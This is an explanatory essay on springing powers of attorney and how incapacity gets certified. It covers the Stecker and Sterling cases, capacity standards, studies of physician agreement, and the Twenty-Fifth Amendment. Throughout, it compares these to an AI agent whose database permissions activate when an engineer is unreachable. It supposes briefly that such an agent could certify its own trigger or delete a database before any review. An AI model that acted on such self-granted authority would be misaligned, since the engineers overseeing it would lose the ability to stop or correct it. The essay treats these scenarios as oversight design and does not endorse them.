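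Mercedes lived with her son Joseph from 2015 and moved to a nursing home in June 2017, aged 90. Another son, William, was living in her house in Bethlehem. Joseph put the house up for sale, and when the Santos family came to view it, William showed them the room he was staying in. They made an offer, and in early February 2018 Joseph accepted it as his mother's agent. The parties later postponed the closing to 15 March to give William time to leave. On 27 February, at the nursing home, Mercedes signed a deed giving the house to William.

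The buyers sued, and after a trial without a jury the court declared William's deed void and ordered the sale to go ahead. William appealed, arguing among other things that the power of attorney had never taken effect. Judge Olson (2021), writing for the Pennsylvania Superior Court in *Stecker, M. v. Goosley, M*, rejected that argument. The decision is not a binding precedent.

Under Pennsylvania law, an agent can have authority beyond what a document grants. That authority can be implied or apparent, or can arise because it would be unfair to let the principal deny it. Apparent authority arises when the principal, by words or conduct, leads outsiders to believe that the agent may act. An agent can't create it by claiming to have it. The trial court had given weight to Joseph's sincere belief that he could sell the house, but Olson called that belief irrelevant. Mercedes's conduct was what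 mattered. She had let Joseph run her affairs since 2013, and there was no evidence that she objected. After she and Joseph learned of the clause, she signed a new power of attorney without it.

This evidence shows what Mercedes wanted more clearly than what the buyers believed, because most of the conduct took place between mother and son, before the Santos family had seen the house. It fits implied authority better than apparent authority, since Mercedes seems to have authorised Joseph by letting him act, whatever the form said. The distinction matters in practice because apparent authority protects outsiders who relied on appearances, while implied authority would bind the principal even towards someone who had seen none.

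There is also some doubt about whether the trigger condition, Mercedes's incapacity, was met. Dr Paige Van Wirt examined her on 7 March 2018, about a month after Joseph accepted the offer, and concluded that she had the capacity to decide what to do with her house. The trial court declined to treat this as expert opinion because Van Wirt had not stated that she held it to a reasonable degree of medical certainty. William's side did not object at the time, so Olson did not review the point. If Van Wirt was right, Joseph's contract stood even though Mercedes was not incapacitated and there was no certificate saying she was.

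On that view of the facts, Mercedes was also capable of deciding what to do with the house, and her last decision was to give it to William. The courts set the deed aside because of how William had obtained it. He knew the house was for sale and had met the buyers, yet he arranged the deed without telling his siblings. The trial court found that he had acted deliberately to stop the sale.

Relying on a principal's silence is difficult in any case of this kind. Mercedes's failure to object is fairly good evidence that she approved only if she was capable, and in that case the condition for a springing power, her incapacity, was absent. The ruling is most persuasive if she was capable throughout and simply wanted Joseph to act for her.

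The Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *Powers of Attorney and Real Estate Transactions* calls the buyers fortunate and says the court could easily have found that Joseph lacked authority. The estate agents might then have faced questions about whether they were negligent in going ahead without verifying the power. The association tells its members to leave that judgement to a lawyer, and notes that the family sued in March 2018 and waited until April 2021 for the appeal ruling.

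A later Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision, *In Re: Koepfinger* (2023), suggests that outsiders should not count on a similar outcome. A daughter had used her father's power of attorney to create an irrevocable trust with herself as trustee. The court held that if a power of attorney is void, anything done under it is void too. This does not directly contradict Stecker, where the document was valid but not yet in effect and the judges found Joseph's authority elsewhere. But it means that an agent whose only claim to authority is a void document cannot use that document to save a transaction.

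### Sterling v. Sterling (California, 2015)

Donald and Rochelle Sterling, a married couple, created a family trust in 1998 and served as its trustees. The trust owned about $2.5 billion of property and, through a company, the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team. Under its terms, a trustee who lost capacity stopped serving. Two licensed physicians had to examine the trustee and certify the incapacity in writing. Assessing capacity had to be "a regular part of their practice", and neither could be "related by blood or marriage to any Trustee or beneficiary".

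In April 2014 a recording became public in which Donald expressed discriminatory views about African Americans, Latinos and other minorities. The National Basketball Association (NBA) banned him for life and moved to end the couple's ownership of the team. Sponsors threatened to leave, and the interim chief executive feared that players and the coach would follow. On 22 May Donald authorised Rochelle in writing to negotiate a sale. She obtained a $2 billion offer from Steven Ballmer, $400 million above the next highest. Donald congratulated her but then refused to sign.

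Rochelle relied on the findings of two doctors to remove Donald as trustee, which left her in sole control of the trust. Dr Meril Sue Platzer, a neurologist, had examined Donald on 19 May and diagnosed Alzheimer's disease, relying partly on a brain scan. Dr James Spar, a geriatric psychiatrist, found test results consistent with early Alzheimer's or another brain disease. Both concluded that Donald could no longer act as trustee. Rochelle signed the terms of the sale and asked the probate court, which supervises trusts, to confirm what she had done.

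The court heard evidence for eight days in July 2014. Donald argued that Rochelle had a secret plan to remove him, that stress had affected his performance, and that the doctors should have told him what the examinations were for. The judge found no credible evidence of a secret plan. Donald had agreed to both examinations, and his expert's only factual support for the claim of stress was having been told that the couple were separated. The judge also found that doctors had no professional duty to warn a patient about the legal consequences of an examination, and accepted evidence that a warning could make the patient tense and distort the results.

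In *Sterling v. Sterling* (2015), the California Court of Appeal upheld the trustee's removal. The trust defined incapacity using a California statute under which a diagnosis alone is not enough. The person must have a mental deficit that bears on the particular decision or task. The court found that link because a trustee of this estate had to manage some 150 apartment buildings and $480 million of debt, and both doctors had warned of serious errors of judgement.

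#### A sale that no appeal could undo

Ballmer completed the purchase on 12 August 2014, while Donald was still contesting it. California's probate code lets a trial court direct a trustee to act despite an appeal, if needed to prevent injury or loss. Anything the trustee does under that direction remains valid "irrespective of the result of the appeal". Earlier decisions had confined the rule to exceptional cases of imminent loss, and the appeal judges thought losing at least $400 million qualified. Donald objected that the team was unique, so money could not make up for losing it. The judges replied that the statute contains no exception for unique property.

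Donald had also tried, unsuccessfully, to stop the sale by revoking the trust on 9 June. The judges held that even if the revocation was valid, a trustee keeps the powers reasonably necessary to wind up a trust, and here those included completing a sale agreed before the revocation.

The California Court of Appeal ruled in November 2015, fifteen months after the sale, and acknowledged that the sale would have stood even if Donald had won. Only the July hearing could have made a difference, because it took place before the sale. An AI agent can delete a database in seconds, so a review that starts after the agent has used its power may, like Donald's appeal, come too late to change the outcome.

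#### Independence when an interested party starts the process

The clause in the Sterling trust excludes doctors in the family, who might have a stake in the result, and doctors who rarely assess capacity, who might do it badly. But a doctor who meets both conditions can still depend on the person who asked for the opinion. The quoted clause does not specify who picks the doctors, who pays them or what they hear about the patient beforehand, and it does not limit how many others can decline to certify first. The appeal judges did not mention who chose or paid Platzer and Spar.

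The last of these gaps can matter a great deal. Suppose that each doctor has a one in ten chance of wrongly finding a capable person incapacitated, and that the doctors' errors are unrelated. If the trust names two doctors in advance, the chance of a false certificate is 1 percent. If an interested party may instead consult ten doctors and use any two who find incapacity, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26 percent. A requirement for two opinions therefore protects the principal much less when the person who wants the certificate can discard the unfavourable ones. There is no suggestion that Rochelle did this.

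Interested parties should still be allowed to start the process. Strangers have little reason to notice that a trustee is failing, and less reason to pay for an examination. In the Kentucky and Illinois cases, nobody obtained the certificate in time, even though the principals had relatives and agents. Allowing only a disinterested person to call in the doctors would produce more such failures. A principal can sensibly restrict the initiator's influence after the first call instead, for example by naming the doctors in advance or requiring disclosure of every examination.

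It is harder to decide whether to warn the person being examined. The probate judge was probably right that a warning can affect the results, but someone who doesn't know they could lose control of their property because of an examination has no reason to bring their own doctor or lawyer. Donald could contest the findings only after Rochelle had acted on them. He had the money to do so within weeks, but most people in his position would not.

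The timing of the certificate is also somewhat suspicious. Platzer examined Donald three days before Donald gave Rochelle written authority to negotiate, and Rochelle relied on the findings only after he refused to sign. Someone who can hold a finding of incapacity in reserve has leverage, because they can accept the principal's decisions until they dislike one and then remove the principal. The finding may still have been correct, and the hearing gave Donald a chance to show otherwise. A principal could reduce this leverage by requiring anyone who receives such a certificate to disclose it at once.

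The doctors used different methods, which gave some protection against shared mistakes. Anxiety about losing the team might have lowered Donald's scores with both of them, but it is much less likely to have affected the brain scan results. The high price had no bearing on whether he was incapacitated, since a capable trustee could have turned down the same offer. It showed that Rochelle used her power well, which was relevant to whether the court should let the sale proceed.

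### Strict reading and authority inferred from conduct

The Kentucky and Illinois judges asked whether a particular document existed on a particular day, a question people could have answered on the day itself. A bank could have asked Kang for Weinstock's letter and, without assessing Miller, learned that it didn't exist. Strict reading also preserves the principal's choice of certifier and discourages people from searching for medical evidence years later, when they know which finding would benefit them.

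But strict reading doesn't consistently protect the principal. The Kentucky court read the clause strictly and struck down what an agent had done with Miller's property. The Illinois court also read strictly, but it let a transfer of Thomas's farmland stand and didn't require the recipient to justify it. Who benefits depends on whether the certificate would have created a power or a duty, and a principal who drafts a trigger clause thinking only of the power may not notice that it also affects the duty.

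The Pennsylvania judges asked what the principal had shown she wanted. This approach suits a case like Mercedes's, in which neither party had noticed the clause and an innocent family had agreed to buy a house. It would have been harsh for them to lose because of a line in an online form. The two approaches differ most clearly in how they treat similar evidence. Miller and Mercedes each seem to have signed a second power of attorney without the strict condition. Olson treated Mercedes's second document as evidence that she had never meant to impose the condition, whereas McNeill set Miller's aside because Kang had not acted under it.

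Inferring authority from conduct risks letting an agent escape a condition by repeatedly ignoring it. Each time Joseph acted without a doctor's statement and nobody objected, the next act looked more legitimate. Eventually, his own record had in effect replaced the statement. Olson required authority to come from the principal's conduct, not the agent's, but the two are hard to separate when the principal's conduct consists mainly of not objecting.

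This is a reason for the company in the server example to prefer the strict approach. Joseph's mother lived in his house for two years and could see at least some of what he did for her. An AI agent may write to a database thousands of times without any engineer looking at the log, so the absence of complaints would be almost no evidence of what the company wanted. Strictness also has fewer drawbacks here than it did in Kentucky, because the permission system can check for a certificate before every write and refuse if there is none. Kang could create and fund a trust without a certificate, and five years passed before anybody asked a court whether he had been entitled to.

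## Medical findings of incapacity

All four documents in those disputes relied on a doctor's written finding. The protection this gives a principal depends on what the doctor has to find and how often doctors get it right.

### The functional standard

Modern statutes presume that people have capacity, and anyone who disputes it must show that the person cannot make a particular decision.

California law presumes that all persons can make decisions and be responsible for them, according to Public.Law's *Probate Code section 810*. Someone with a mental or physical disorder may still be able to sign a contract, marry or make a will. A court should therefore base a finding of incapacity on a deficit in the person's mental functions rather than on a diagnosis, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code* (2025). Section 811, in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), requires evidence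 of a deficit in at least one listed function, such as alertness and attention, and of a correlation between that deficit and the decision in question. A man who never knows what day it is has a deficit in orientation, one of the listed functions, but that deficit may not affect whether he can choose someone to look after his money.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, has a similar test. A person lacks capacity in a matter if, at the time, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make the decision. Under section 3, they are unable to make it if they lack any one of four abilities: to understand the relevant information, to retain it, to use or weigh it, and to communicate the decision by any means.

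Suppose a woman with early dementia has to decide about a hip operation. Her doctor must first take all practicable steps to help her decide, which may mean using simple language or a drawing. She needs to know roughly what will happen if she has the operation, if she refuses it and if she makes no decision. If she understands this in the morning but forgets it by the evening, she can still have had capacity in the morning. If she follows the explanation and refuses because she hates hospitals, she has capacity, even if her doctor thinks the choice is unwise. If she cannot remember that her hip is broken for long enough to decide, she probably lacks capacity for this decision, but she may still have capacity to decide where to live.

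A certificate under this standard covers much less than those in the court disputes, where one doctor's letter would have transferred control of all of a principal's property. This makes it more accurate, but a patient may need a new certificate for each decision, and somebody has to be available to issue it. New York and England handle this problem in nearly opposite ways.

### New York's clinician and the patient's objection

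New Yorkers can name a health care agent in a health care proxy. The New York State Senate's *Determination of lack of capacity to make health care decisions* (2025) requires the attending practitioner, the clinician in charge of the patient's care, to certify incapacity in writing "to a reasonable degree of medical certainty" before the agent may start deciding. The certificate must cover the cause, nature, extent and probable duration of the incapacity.

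In New York, another clinician must confirm the patient's incapacity before the agent may refuse life-sustaining treatment. If the supposed cause is mental illness and the patient is in a general hospital or psychiatric facility, a qualified psychiatrist must make or confirm the finding. A clinician whom the patient has appointed as agent may not make the finding, so the state rules out self-certification even by agents with the right training.

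The agent can still start the process by requesting a determination, which the attending practitioner must then make. This closes a gap in the rules for financial powers, which don't require a doctor to examine anybody.

The clinician must promptly tell the patient about the finding, orally and in writing, if there is any sign that the patient could understand. The patient may then object to the finding or to anything the agent decides, without giving reasons or finding another doctor. The objection prevails unless a court rules that the patient lacks capacity, a protection Donald Sterling did not have.

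Before carrying out a later decision by the agent, the practitioner must also confirm in writing that the patient is still incapacitated. If the patient regains capacity, the agent's authority stops and resumes only after a new finding of incapacity.

An objection rule this strong can keep a health care agent's authority from taking effect when it is needed, because a person can object without understanding what is happening. A delirious patient who pushes the nurse away has arguably objected, and section 2983 contains no exception for emergencies. New York accepts some of these failures in order to make it very hard to override a capable patient.

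### England and the agent's reasonable belief

In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney can let an agent make decisions about the principal's personal welfare, including medical treatment. Under section 11 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the agent (the "donee") can make these decisions only when the principal lacks capacity or "the donee reasonably believes" that they do. The section does not require a doctor's opinion or a written finding, so the agent can lawfully certify the condition for their own authority.

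The government's commentary, *Explanatory Notes, Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005), states the rule more strictly than section 11 does, saying that an agent "cannot act where the donor has capacity". On that wording, an agent who made an honest mistake would have had no authority. Under section 11, the agent's reasonable belief that the donor lacks capacity is enough, even if it is wrong. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, had required the certificate in addition to actual disability.

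The English rule is easier to defend than it first appears. Capacity is judged separately for each decision, so an agent caring for someone with dementia may have to judge it several times a day, over a bath, a flu jab or a change of diet, and no doctor could certify every case. The agent's belief that the principal lacks capacity must also be reasonable, which an outsider can assess later, and the agent must follow the Act's general principles, including the duty to help the principal decide first. Welfare decisions seldom enrich the agent as a house sale might, although an heir deciding about a parent's treatment is an obvious exception.

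The Act is stricter where a mistake would do more harm. An agent can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it. If the principal resists, the agent may use force only when they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to the principal, and the force must be proportionate to that harm. While somebody seeks a court's decision, carers have a limited and mostly reversible interim power under section 6 to give life-sustaining treatment or prevent a serious deterioration, even against the agent's wishes.

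Under section 11, however, the principal's objection has no automatic effect. A capable woman whose son reasonably believes she is confused would have to persuade him or a doctor, or get to court. His belief may stay reasonable for some time, because he expects to see signs of confusion and so sees them.

### Objections under the 2023 uniform Act

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), from the same body that wrote the uniform statute on financial powers, specifies who may certify incapacity rather than leaving that choice to the patient. A physician, a psychologist or, in states that choose to add them, certain other trained professionals must examine the patient and sign a finding. The Act bars the patient's partner and relatives, the surrogate (whoever would decide for the patient) and the surrogate's relatives from making that finding.

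The drafters' comment does not explain why an agent may certify incapacity for decisions about a bank account but not about an operation. One possible reason is that a hospital patient nearly always has a clinician at hand, whereas someone whose bills are piling up may not have seen a doctor for months. Another is that a financial loss is easier to reverse than the loss of a limb.

The uniform Act of 1993 did not cover what happens when a patient disagrees with a finding of incapacity. Under the 2023 Act, the patient can object orally, in writing or by any other act that makes the objection clear. Everyone must then treat the patient as having capacity unless the patient withdraws the objection, a court finds incapacity, a second qualified professional unrelated to the first confirms the finding, or the patient needs a prompt decision to avoid imminent death or serious harm.

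If the patient asks for life-sustaining treatment and the surrogate wants to stop it, only a court can overrule the patient, and it needs clear and convincing evidence. A second professional's agreement is not enough. Suggested deadlines give the court seven days to hear the case and seven more to decide. The emergency exception and the life-support rule both favour keeping the patient alive during a dispute, which leaves the most room to correct a mistake. Utah's version of the Act, the *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, took effect on 1 January 2026.

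The main difference from New York is that a second clinician can override most objections without a judge. This is quicker and cheaper, and it suits a patient whose delirium will end before any hearing. But section 5 does not require the second professional to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, or limit how many professionals a hospital may ask. The second opinion's value depends heavily on how well two experts agree when they judge independently.

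An objection rule would have few drawbacks for the company in the server example. A patient's objection is weak evidence of capacity, because incapacitated people object too, but an engineer who replies "stop" has shown they are reachable, which disproves half of the trigger condition. The agent would need to announce its certificate on every channel the engineer might see, as New York requires notice to the patient, and the permission system, not the agent, would need to act on the reply.

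### Kappa, or agreement beyond chance

Simple percentages overstate how well experts agree, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two doctors examine the same 100 patients and each finds 20 of them incapacitated. If their findings were unrelated, they would still both find about 4 patients incapacitated and about 64 capable, and so agree on about 68. If they actually agree on 84, they agree on 16 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 32, so their kappa is 16/32, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

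*Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997) applied this measure to people at the border of incapacity. Five physicians experienced in assessing dementia patients watched videotaped interviews with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people, all following the same script. The physicians did not know who had a diagnosis, and each judged separately whether the person could consent to treatment.

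The physicians agreed 98 percent of the time about the healthy group and 56 percent about the patients. Two people tossing coins would agree 50 percent of the time. The kappa for the patients was 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance, and seven of the ten pairs of physicians disagreed significantly. The reported kappa for the healthy group was 1.00, which seems inconsistent with 98 percent agreement, but the result for the patients doesn't depend on it.

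The rate of agreement also limits how accurate the physicians could have been. If 56 percent is the average over pairs, a typical pair disagreed on 44 percent of the patients. One of the two was wrong each time, so the physicians were wrong about at least 22 percent of the patients on average. This assumes that every patient was either capable or incapable. If some were not clearly either, their cases had no correct answer, and the fault lies in the standard rather than the doctors.

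Unlike in a clinic, the physicians could not ask follow-up questions or speak to a patient's family. The sample was also small, with five physicians at one medical centre. Still, more independent certifiers would be hard to find, because these physicians had no stake in the answers and did not know the diagnoses.

### What a specific standard changed

*Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson, 2000) reported a similar experiment, except that the physicians judged each person against five specific legal standards before giving a personal verdict. Five physicians watched 21 people with Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy older people respond to two imaginary medical problems, a tumour and a heart condition. The standards included whether the person could state a choice at all, give rational reasons for it, and understand the situation and the options.

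Agreement on the personal verdicts for the patients was 76 percent, with a kappa of 0.48. Marson concluded that physicians become more consistent when they know the specific standards. But some of the improvement over 1997 may come from easier cases, because 11 of the 21 patients had moderate rather than mild disease, and a more impaired patient is probably easier to judge. The physicians also used a different interview, which makes the results harder to compare.

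Of the separate standards, the physicians agreed most often on whether the patient had stated a choice, at 84 percent, but this agreement did not clearly exceed chance. Presumably nearly every patient could state a choice, so the physicians had little to disagree about. The highest kappa Marson reported was 0.57, for understanding. The physicians agreed only 67 percent of the time on whether the patient appreciated the consequences of a choice. Some of the functions listed in a statute can therefore be much harder to judge than others.

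### Reviews and newer studies

The evidence from psychiatric wards is more favourable. In *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024) reviewed 20 studies, ten of which measured agreement between assessors. Five of those ten reported kappas from 0.85 to above 0.95. The reviewers conclude that trained people can replicate each other's assessments, and that the results should ease fears that the assessments are subjective. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, the review they were updating, had reached much the same conclusion.

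These figures do not contradict the Alzheimer's studies, because the review left out research that dealt only with dementia, and many patients on a ward have capacity that is obvious either way. Assessors generally used a structured interview, often sitting in on the same conversation, and only three of the 20 studies used blind evaluators. The reviewers acknowledge that structured scales may have made agreement better than it is in ordinary practice, and that the studies did not report what assessors disagreed about. In ordinary practice, only 4 percent of psychiatrists use such tools, according to Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025) in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR*. For early Alzheimer's disease, *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* still describes a lack of standard procedures and large differences between physicians.

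Even when assessors agree closely, their findings depend on the standard they apply. The most common tool in the review, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, scores understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the expression of a choice, but sets no cut-off score for incapacity. Researchers who applied a very low cut-off to a group of 215 Irish inpatients found 1.86 percent totally incapable of consenting. When they applied Irish legal criteria to the same group, they found that 34.9 percent lacked capacity. The change of standard raised the count from about 4 patients to 75, a difference that could arise without any assessor making a mistake.

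How an assessor presents the decision also affects the result. Marcó-García and colleagues found that 25 to 43 percent of patients lacked capacity when an assessment covered one treatment decision, but 69 percent did when it covered two at once. An interested party can make a finding of incapacity more likely, without saying anything untrue, by arranging a long and complicated interview. Capacity can also change over time. In one study of 160 patients, the share lacking capacity fell from 24.3 percent at admission to 5.4 percent at follow-up, which supports New York's rule that clinicians must keep checking.

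The reviewers also note that some professionals treat refusing treatment as incapacity. Clinicians gain no property from a finding of incapacity, but they have a view about the treatment, and a patient's refusal can block the treatment they favour. If doctors question capacity mainly when patients disagree with them, disagreement is the trigger condition in practice. The English rule about unwise decisions forbids this reasoning, but it is hard to tell from a signed form whether the doctor followed the rule.

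Structured assessments are not always more accurate than clinical judgement. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) studied 195 patients on a Swiss medical ward. Excluding 38 who were unconscious or severely impaired, a senior psychiatrist judged 14 incapable. A short questionnaire identified 5 of the 14 and wrongly flagged 12 patients whom the psychiatrist thought capable. Experienced clinicians using their own judgement did better on both counts, identifying 8 and wrongly flagging 5. These comparisons assume that the psychiatrist was always right. Marcó-García and colleagues advise against relying on structured assessments alone.

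### Language models as assessors

Researchers have started to test whether AI could help with these findings. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (2026), Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues gave language models standardised descriptions of legal-capacity cases and compared their answers with the recommendations of an interdisciplinary medical board in Turkey. The researchers treat the models as support for human decisions, not as certifiers.

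This kind of test covers only the last step of an assessment. Somebody has already met the person, decided which facts matter and written them down, and much of the disagreement between physicians may arise in those earlier steps. The test also measures agreement with a board, so a model that reproduced all of the board's mistakes would get a perfect score.

*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* suggests AI could help assess capacity, and mentions an algorithm that scored surgical patients' pain from their faces. It gave exactly the right score in 53 percent of cases, compared with 14.9 percent for nurses. Pain is easier for an algorithm to assess than capacity because patients can report a number for it to match. For capacity, the only comparable standard is the opinion of experts, who may agree only 56 percent of the time.

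A single model would be consistent, since it can apply the same criteria to every patient. But its agreement with itself, like agreement among copies of an AI agent, does not confirm its findings, because a high kappa could reflect repeated errors.

### Another expert or a clearer standard

A principal worried about wrong findings might ask for two experts instead of one. The lowest error rate compatible with the 1997 figures is 22 percent. If that rate applies equally to capable and incapacitated people, a single expert would wrongly certify 22 percent of capable people and miss 22 percent of incapacitated people. If two experts must both find incapacity and their errors are independent, the chance of wrongly certifying a capable person falls to 0.22², or about 5 percent, but the chance of missing an incapacitated person rises to 1 − 0.78², or about 39 percent.

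The alternative is to keep one expert and use a more precise standard. The 76 percent agreement in Marson's later study is compatible with an error rate as low as 12 percent, and at that rate both errors become rarer. These figures are only illustrative, since real error rates could be higher and the later patients were probably easier to judge. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Adding a second expert mostly exchanges one error for the other, while a standard that experts can apply more accurately reduces both.

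A second expert is still worth having when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as when an agent wants to withdraw life support. A second expert also helps against bribery and carelessness, which a clear standard does little to prevent. But when a patient's capacity is borderline and the test is vague, two honest doctors may both be guessing. Karneboge and colleagues tried to make the test more specific. They surveyed 21 international experts about what a patient should understand before taking a new type of Alzheimer's drug, and the panel agreed on 85 percent of the treatment's features, 90 percent of its benefits and 88 percent of its risks. An assessor with that list has far less to decide alone about what the patient should understand.

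The Irish figures show that a standard can be clear and still be the wrong one. A company could replace "the engineer is unreachable" with "the engineer has not answered three calls to two numbers in fifteen minutes", and every certifier would give the same answer, whether or not it had a stake in the result. But the engineer might have been replying in the team's chat channel the whole time.

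## The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and the disabled president

American constitutional law specifies in detail who can certify that a president is unable to do the job, but it leaves the standard vague. The Constitution of 1787 provided that a president's powers would pass to the vice president in case of "inability", but it did not define the word or name anyone to decide. John Dickinson, a delegate to the convention that drafted it, asked what the word meant and who would decide. According to the law professors Kalt and Pozen, nobody recorded an answer. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, largely settled who decides but did not define inability.

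The vice president resembles an agent under a springing power of attorney, with the president as principal, although the voters elected both. Under section 4 of the amendment, the vice president gains the president's powers when the president is found unable to carry out the duties of the office. The vice president must take part in that finding but cannot make it alone.

### Before the amendment

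President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in 1919 but stayed in office. Secretary of State Robert Lansing called cabinet meetings to keep the government running and suggested that Vice President Thomas Marshall take over. Wilson forced Lansing to resign. According to *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning* (Gustafson, 2009), Marshall let the First Lady govern in Wilson's place because he was afraid of crossing her and the president's other protectors.

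This was a failure to activate under a constitution that named no one to certify a president's disability. Chester Arthur had faced a similar difficulty in 1881, when a gunman shot President James Garfield and shouted that Arthur was president now. Arthur could hardly have claimed the president's powers while Garfield lay dying without seeming to profit from the shooting.

President Dwight Eisenhower, who had three disabling illnesses in office, made an arrangement by letter with Vice President Richard Nixon in 1958. If Eisenhower could not declare his own inability, Nixon could declare it after whatever consultation Nixon thought appropriate. Nixon could therefore certify the condition for his own expanded powers, but Eisenhower could take those powers back whenever he decided he had recovered. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson signed identical letters with their vice presidents, according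 to the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*, a pair of essays by John Feerick, a lawyer who helped draft the amendment. This safeguard protected a healthy president well, but it also let a confused president return too early.

### Section 4, step by step

The process begins when the vice president and a majority of the heads of the 15 executive departments, at least nine people in total, declare in writing that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties" of the office. They send the declaration to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the vice president immediately becomes acting president. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), by a Yale law clinic, specifies that the transfer happens when they send the declaration, not when it arrives. Section 4 does not require a medical examination.

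The president can respond by sending the same two leaders a written declaration that no inability exists, and does not have to provide evidence. The president then resumes power unless the vice president and a cabinet majority repeat their finding within four days. If they do, Congress must assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session, and it has 21 days to decide the dispute. The vice president remains acting president only if two-thirds of each house find the president unable.

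Suppose the vice president and eight department heads send their declaration on 1 March, while Congress is away, and the president objects the next day. The vice president and department heads have until 6 March to repeat their declaration. If they do so that day, Congress has until 8 March to assemble and until 29 March to decide. The president could therefore be out of power for 27 days after objecting, even if Congress never agrees that the president was unable to serve.

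According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), a president who contests the finding regains the powers if Congress votes the finding down, declines to vote or misses the deadline. With all 100 senators present, 34 can restore the president's powers even if the entire House votes to withhold them. Nine officials can therefore take the powers away quickly, but they need overwhelming support in Congress to keep the president from regaining them. A president who loses can appeal again. Senator Birch Bayh, the amendment's main author, expected presidents to do so sparingly, because repeated appeals would affect how Congress saw their mental capacity.

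### Who holds power during the contest

The text is ambiguous about who holds power during the four days after the president objects. The president "shall resume" the powers "unless" the vice president and cabinet send a second declaration within that time. In 2003, Gregory Jacob read this to mean that the president resumes at once and loses power again if the second declaration arrives. Gustafson calls this a misreading, because the drafters wanted to stop power from passing back and forth between the vice president and a president whose capacity was in doubt. The Heritage Foundation's essay on section 4 also describes the president as out of power while the vice president and cabinet decide. The Supreme Court has never definitively interpreted the amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1*.

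The drafters' reading is better, partly because on Jacob's reading a president could object, regain power and fire the department heads before they signed again. The drafters said that acting heads could take part, so the fired heads' deputies might be able to sign instead, but the text refers only to "principal officers" and scholars still debate the point.

The drafters' reading still exposes a capable president to considerable harm from a false activation. An acting president immediately has all the powers of the office, and no rule bars irreversible decisions while the dispute continues. Gustafson argues that even four days may be enough for a vice president to carry out whatever plan motivated the declaration. By the time Congress votes, the vice president may also have shown the public that he or she can govern competently. An impeached president, by contrast, keeps the powers of the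 office until the Senate convicts.

The drafters accepted this risk for a reason. Bayh gave the example of a president who was unconscious for only 30 minutes while missiles flew towards the country. With less interim power, the vice president might not have been able to respond. But the vice president gets the same full power when there is no emergency and the only question is whether an ageing president has declined too far. Section 4 could have distinguished the two cases, though an acting president would then have had to argue about which one applied.

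### Why the vice president and cabinet decide

The drafters thought that people close to the president would know the facts and that the public would trust their decision. The president had also chosen them, much as a principal names a trusted certifier in a power of attorney. Giving them the initial decision kept it within the executive branch, and Congress would become involved only if the president objected.

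Requiring the vice president's agreement also keeps the presidency from passing to someone who believes the president is still fit. The cabinet, in turn, checks a vice president who is too eager to take over. Department heads owe their jobs to the president and do not inherit the office, so they have less to gain from a false finding.

Most of these people also have reasons not to act when the president really is unable. Robert Kennedy, then a senator, recalled Lansing's dismissal and worried that the conflict could be worse once the cabinet had a formal procedure. A president who suspects a declaration is coming can fire department heads until the moment they send it. Loyalty may also prevent a declaration, even if the president threatens no one. In April 2026, PolitiFact judged that section 4 would not be used against President Donald Trump because Vice President JD Vance and the cabinet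 strongly supported him.

A commission at the Miller Center, a research institute on the presidency, concluded in 1988 that vice presidents had historically refused power instead of seizing it. Gustafson replies that the commission's examples came from before the amendment, when vice presidents had no clear procedure, and that the office has become more powerful since. The reply is fair, but the cases of Vice Presidents Arthur and Marshall still show that having something to gain can make a certifier too cautious, because a correct finding may look like ambition.

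Because section 4 requires the vice president's participation, nobody can use it if the vice presidency is vacant or the vice president is incapacitated too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) describes proposals for Congress to let the next person in the line of succession take part instead. A company that required both its AI agent's report and a manager's confirmation before giving the agent access to a database would likewise need someone who could step in if the manager were unavailable.

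### Replacing the cabinet with a commission

Congress can name another body to act with the vice president in the cabinet's place, but it has never done so. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026), a bill Representative Jamie Raskin introduced in April, would create a commission of 17. Congressional leaders of both parties would choose eight physicians, half of them psychiatrists, and eight former senior officials. These 16 would then elect a chair. Serving politicians, federal employees and members of the armed forces could not join, so no member would risk losing a government job.

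The commission would examine the president only if Congress directed it to by resolution. It would have 72 hours to conduct the examination and another 72 to report, and it could consider a refusal to be examined. If the vice president disagreed, the report would have to include the reasons. That disagreement would still block a transfer of power, because section 4 requires the vice president to join the declaration whichever body acts.

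The bill would make the finding more independent but possibly much slower. Rep. Jamie Raskin's office says the vice president could act with either the cabinet or the commission, but Bayh had told the Senate that a new body would replace the cabinet. If Bayh was right, the vice president could no longer act with a cabinet majority and would have to wait for a resolution and an examination even if the president were unconscious. Congress could avoid this delay by letting the commission act without a resolution when the president is plainly unconscious. The president could also veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override.

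### Section 3, under which presidents certify their own inability

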